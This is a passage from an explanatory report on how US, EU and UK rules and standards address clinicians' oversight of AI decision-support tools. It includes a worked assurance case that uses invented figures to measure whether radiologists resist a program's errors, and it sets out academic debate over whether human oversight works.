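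In *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) explains how it interprets the criteria. The FDA revised this guidance on 6 January 2026 and reissued it on 29 January, and the later version is current. Gonzalez and Newberger (2026), in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, found it unusual that the agency made more than minor changes on 6 January without asking for public comment.

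| Question | 2022 guidance | January 2026 guidance |
|---|---|---|
| May the software give a single recommendation? | A specific diagnosis or directive generally failed criterion 3 | More explicitly permitted |
| What if the decision is urgent? | The software failed criterion 3 | Urgency mainly counts under criterion 4, along with the level of automation |

Hardian Health's *The FDA's 2026 Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Guidance Update* describes the first change in a comparison. This change doesn't obviously reduce safety, since the radiologists in Spitzer and colleagues' experiment followed wrong advice more often when it came as a ranked list. The second change makes sense in principle, because a clinician with ten seconds to act has no time for review. However, the National Law Review reports that at least one passage in the guidance still treats urgent software as failing criterion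 3, possibly through an oversight, which leaves developers of emergency software unsure whether it meets that criterion.

Criterion 4 is the US counterpart of human oversight. According to the law firm Frier Levitt, the FDA recommends showing the clinician the software's intended use, the patient population, the required inputs, and a plain account of how the developer built and validated the algorithm. This information describes the software but doesn't measure whether clinicians detect errors, and the criterion itself concerns what the software is *intended* to enable. A program like CORA could show its sources for every answer and still give persuasive citations for nearly half of its mistakes. A developer who wants evidence that clinicians review the output independently, and not just that they can, has to measure RSR.

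### The UK's unfinished rules

In the UK, software with a medical purpose comes under the existing medical device regulations, which the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) enforces. Stricter duties to monitor devices after sale took effect in Great Britain in June 2025, but there is no equivalent of Article 14 of the EU AI Act, which requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems.

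The National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare, an independent body, published its *Recommendations for a future regulatory framework* in September 2026. These are advice to the MHRA and the government, and a formal response is still to come. Demand for change appears strong. HTN's *National commission into AI regulation highlights shared accountability, post-market surveillance, innovation* (2026) reports that 73% of the 761 respondents to the commission's call for evidence considered the present framework insufficient, but they chose to take part, so the figure doesn't measure opinion across the health service.

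### Standards that turn users into evidence

Laws state aims such as "effective" oversight, and developers look to standards and guidelines for methods. Four documents cover much of this subject, but their requirements differ greatly.

| Document | Evidence about users | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 13482, personal care robots | A risk assessment that allows for users' differing knowledge, experience and physical condition | Whether users rely on the robot appropriately |
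| IEC 62366-1, usability of medical devices | Tests in which representative users carry out tasks where a mistake could cause harm | The number of users and the acceptable error rate |
| BS 8611, ethical hazards of robots | An ethical risk assessment, with checks that can include users' own views | Any binding pass mark |
| DECIDE-AI, early clinical studies of AI decision support | A report on who used the system, how they used it and when they disagreed with it | Whether the results are good enough |

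The 2014 edition of ISO 13482 covers robots that fetch and carry objects, robots that physically assist a person, and robots that carry a person. The hazards it covers include wrong autonomous decisions and people failing to notice the robot. It excludes medical devices, so a walking robot sold for rehabilitation needs a different standard from one sold as a household aid, even if the two are built from identical parts. A revision widens the scope to service robots generally, so developers should confirm which edition is in force before they design tests around it.

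IEC 62366-1, published in 2015 and amended in 2020, comes closest to a test of reliance. It requires the manufacturer to describe the users and their surroundings, list the mistakes they might make, improve the design through early trials, and then run a final evaluation on the dangerous tasks. It defines a use error as an action or failure to act that leads to a different result from the one the manufacturer intended or the user expected. A clinician accepting a program's wrong diagnosis can fit that definition, but the final evaluation will include this error only if the manufacturer has listed it among the dangerous scenarios.

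Sample size is another limit. The FDA's separate guidance on human factors recommends at least 15 people from each distinct user group. If one user in ten makes a certain mistake, a test with 15 users will miss it about one time in five (0.9¹⁵ = 0.21). Such a test is good for finding a confusing button but too small to establish an RSR of 80%.

BS 8611 is a British guide to harms that a conventional safety analysis might leave out, such as deception, loss of privacy and excessive attachment to a robot. A team could use it to identify relevant harms and then write SLEEC rules to address them.

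DECIDE-AI, a reporting guideline that Vasey and colleagues published in 2022, covers small studies that test AI decision-support programs in live care before a large trial. Among other things, it asks researchers to describe users' training, report when and why users departed from the program's recommendations, and look for learning curves. A paper can follow every item and still report that clinicians ignored the program completely. That finding is useful because the developer learns it before paying for a large trial.

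### A worked assurance case

A hospital needs to know whether a particular assistant is fit for use by its own staff, and none of these documents settles that. An assurance case is a structured argument that the assistant is fit for that use. It consists of a claim, the reasoning behind it, the evidence, and the assumptions on which the evidence depends. The short example below, with invented figures, is for a program that helps radiologists find pneumonia on chest X-rays.

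| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Claim | At this hospital, radiologists are more accurate with the program than without it, and they keep at least 80% of their right answers when it is wrong |
| Argument | The program is accurate on local patients, its users can resist its errors, and the test resembles daily work |
| Evidence on accuracy | In 8,000 readings by 20 local radiologists, accuracy was 80% alone and 89% with the program, which was itself right 90% of the time |
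| Evidence on reliance | The radiologists adopted 65% of the correct answers they had missed (RAIR), and kept 340 of 400 right answers when the program was wrong (an RSR of 85%, with a 95% interval of 81% to 88%) |
| Assumption about the user | A radiologist records an answer before seeing the program's, and has at least two minutes for each scan |

A reviewer should examine the assumption most closely. If the hospital's software displays the program's answer as soon as the scan opens, we can learn little from the study about daily use. The developer can fix this by making the interface withhold the answer at first, which turns an assumption about the radiologist into a requirement on the software. It is harder to ensure that the radiologist spends the two minutes looking at the scan. A log can record how long a scan was open but not whether anybody was looking at it, and only the hospital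 can provide enough staff to allow that time.

That interval may also be too narrow, because it treats the 400 decisions as independent, when a few overly trusting radiologists could account for most of the losses. If the decisions carry only as much information as 200 independent ones, the lower limit drops to 79%, and the evidence is no longer enough to support the claim. The developer would then need more radiologists, since having the same 20 read more scans would help less.

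As in the CORA study, reading each scan a second time could explain part of the rise in accuracy, so testing the first half of the claim also requires a comparison group that reads each scan twice without the program.

### When the model or its users change

The assurance case describes one version of the program and one group of people. US law lets a developer obtain clearance for some later changes in advance, through a predetermined change control plan. The plan describes the intended changes, the method for making and testing them, and their likely benefits and risks. The EU has a similar provision for systems that continue to learn. A change that the provider specified at the original assessment doesn't require a new assessment.

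Such a plan can miss changes in how people respond to the program. Suppose the developer retrains the program and its accuracy rises from 90% to 94%. The radiologists learn that it is rarely wrong and stop looking as hard, so RSR falls from 85% to 60%, while RAIR stays at 65%. If the radiologists alone would still have been right in half of the cases the program gets wrong, overall accuracy rises from 89% to nearly 90%, but in 8,000 readings they now give up 96 right answers instead of 60. The update would pass if the plan tested only the program or only joint accuracy, even though the second half of the hospital's claim would have failed.

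| Change | What triggers formal review | What a developer should test again |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining within an agreed plan | Nothing, if the update passes the plan's own tests | RAIR and RSR, with both versions |
| Change outside the plan | In the US, a possible significant effect on safety or effectiveness; in the EU, an effect on compliance or intended purpose | The whole reader study, unless the change clearly can't affect readers |
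| New users, such as family doctors | Usually a change in the intended use | Usability and reliance among the new users |
| The same users grow less careful | Nothing automatic | RSR, and performance without the program |

Rules about product changes don't cover the case in the last row, because nobody has altered the product. Only monitoring can reveal the problem. EU providers of high-risk systems will have to monitor them after sale, but the 2026 amendment dropped the plan for a mandatory template. The Commission must instead publish guidance with a voluntary template by September 2027, and it could easily include a few lines on reliance.

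At the hospital in the example, the monitor could use the answers that radiologists record before they see the program's answers. In about one reading in 20, the radiologist is right and the program is wrong, so 3,000 readings would yield about 150 such cases, enough to estimate RSR to within about six percentage points. The hospital would also need a confirmed diagnosis for each patient. If it only follows up patients whose scans look suspicious, it will miss errors that the radiologist and the program both made.

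### Can people do what oversight rules ask?

Ben Green, in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), argues that much of this regulation wrongly assumes people can reliably oversee algorithms. He examined 41 policies that restrict fully automated decisions, protect human discretion or require "meaningful" human input. The evidence suggests that people defer to bad advice, override good advice, and don't become much better at telling the two apart when they see explanations. Green argues that requiring such oversight also does harm, because it lends legitimacy to flawed algorithms and lets agencies and suppliers shift blame to the human overseer.

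Others have made the same complaint about the AI Act. *The EU AI Act looks to implement human oversight*, a forum post, objects that Article 14 relies on human oversight without evidence that such oversight works. In IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, a practitioner warns that too many people treat it as a cure-all.

The mammography experiments support Green's first step, which is strong as a claim about untested oversight but goes too far as a claim about what people can ever do. Very experienced readers in the aneurysm study resisted false marks as well with the AI as without it, and the physicians who used CORA corrected far more answers than they made wrong. Green was also writing about government decisions, such as those in courts and welfare offices, where no one may ever learn whether a decision was right. A hospital can often compare a reading with a later diagnosis,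 so it has a better chance of finding out whether its overseers do their job well.

Defenders of human oversight mostly respond to criticism by specifying it more tightly. In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024), Sterz and colleagues propose that an effective overseer needs the power to intervene, adequate knowledge of the system and situation, self-control, and suitable intentions. A developer can test at least the first two. For example, a clinician who sees an agent's decision only after the prescription has gone out lacks the power to intervene, whatever her training.

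Johann Laux, in *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of AI* (2023), shifts the burden of oversight from individuals to institutions. He assumes that overseers may be incompetent or biased and proposes safeguards such as collective decisions, limited terms of office and outside accountability. A hospital could set up a committee that reviews a sample of the program's accepted and rejected advice and can withdraw the program.

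Green's remedy is close to this. He would require an agency to show that an algorithm is suitable and that its proposed form of oversight works, then submit both to democratic review before using it. The disagreement is therefore more about who has to prove what, and when, than about whether humans should be involved. Article 14 leaves room for a strict answer because it requires that people can oversee a system "effectively". A standard could define that word by a minimum RSR in a test with planted errors. Without such a definition, a provider can cite the stop button and the warning, and a clinician who accepts a wrong answer will have trouble showing that the design was at fault.
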